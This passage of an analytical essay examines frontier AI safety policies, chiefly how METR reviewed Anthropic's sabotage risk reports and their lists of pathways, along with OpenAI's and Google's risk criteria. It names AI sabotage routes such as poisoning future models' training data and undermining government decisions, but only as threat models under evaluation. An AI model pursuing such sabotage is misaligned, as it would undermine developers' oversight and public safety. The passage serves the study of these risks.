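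The policy also requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months, and each report may describe its models as they were up to 30 days earlier. A reader could therefore be relying on seven-month-old information. At the growth rate METR measured in late 2026, time horizons would nearly quadruple in that time. To shorten the gap, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Those triggers are tied to new models, so they might not apply when a new scaffold makes an old model more dangerous.

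Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tracked a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm would be either immediate or impossible to undo. A second group of "research categories" covered possible dangers that didn't yet meet these criteria. Requiring risks to be measurable is practical, because a company can't set a threshold for something it can't test, but it also favors dangers researchers already understand well enough to test. Google's April 2026 framework relies on foreseeable paths to harm and a commitment to look for further domains.

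Companies' frontier AI safety policies are meant to change. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists update plans and evaluation timetables among their shared features. A company can therefore add a risk to its policy when someone discovers it, but the model may already be in use by then.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's lists

Anthropic's 2025 pilot report divided the risk of sabotage by its models into nine pathways, such as poisoning the training data of future models and sabotaging decisions in major governments. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees that low risk on all nine would indicate low sabotage risk overall, and gives the reasoning for this inference its highest rating, "sufficient". Anthropic's definition of sabotage made the inference easier to support by excluding other dangers, such as helping novices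 make biological weapons.

Anthropic's next report, on Claude Opus 4.6, had only eight pathways, with no separate entry for leaks that sabotage the developer. METR again agreed that the list was enough and gave the step the same rating. Anthropic may have judged that the missing pathway added little risk or overlapped with another. METR was assessing whether the pathways supported a conclusion of "very low but not negligible" risk, and a list can support that conclusion without including every pathway. The same list would be much weaker support for a numerical limit such as one in ten million a year.

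METR did find a gap in Anthropic's list of claims that had to remain true for the conclusion to apply to later models. METR wanted to add that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale, because such a company might have weaker safeguards and so give the model more opportunity for sabotage. A business deal could therefore make Anthropic's conclusion fail even if the model stayed the same.

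METR also doubted that a small survey of Anthropic's staff would reliably catch worrying capabilities as they emerged. This survey was the main evidence for an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do by itself. Such a survey is easy to repeat, but it is a poor indicator if employees haven't tried the tasks that matter.

In its review of the February 2026 report's section on automated research, METR objected that the argument concentrated on AI that fully automates AI research and missed another route to harm. AI might greatly speed up the research before automating all of it, which METR said could also contribute to the danger. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy covers part of this route. Its threshold for automated research also counts a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation, but not a smaller speed-up.

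Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) explicitly claims that its list is adequate. "Threat modeling is sufficient" is one of the eight claims in its section on misalignment. The section also states as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A reviewer who finds a missing pathway can therefore challenge a specific claim, whereas the factory press diagram offered no such claim to challenge.
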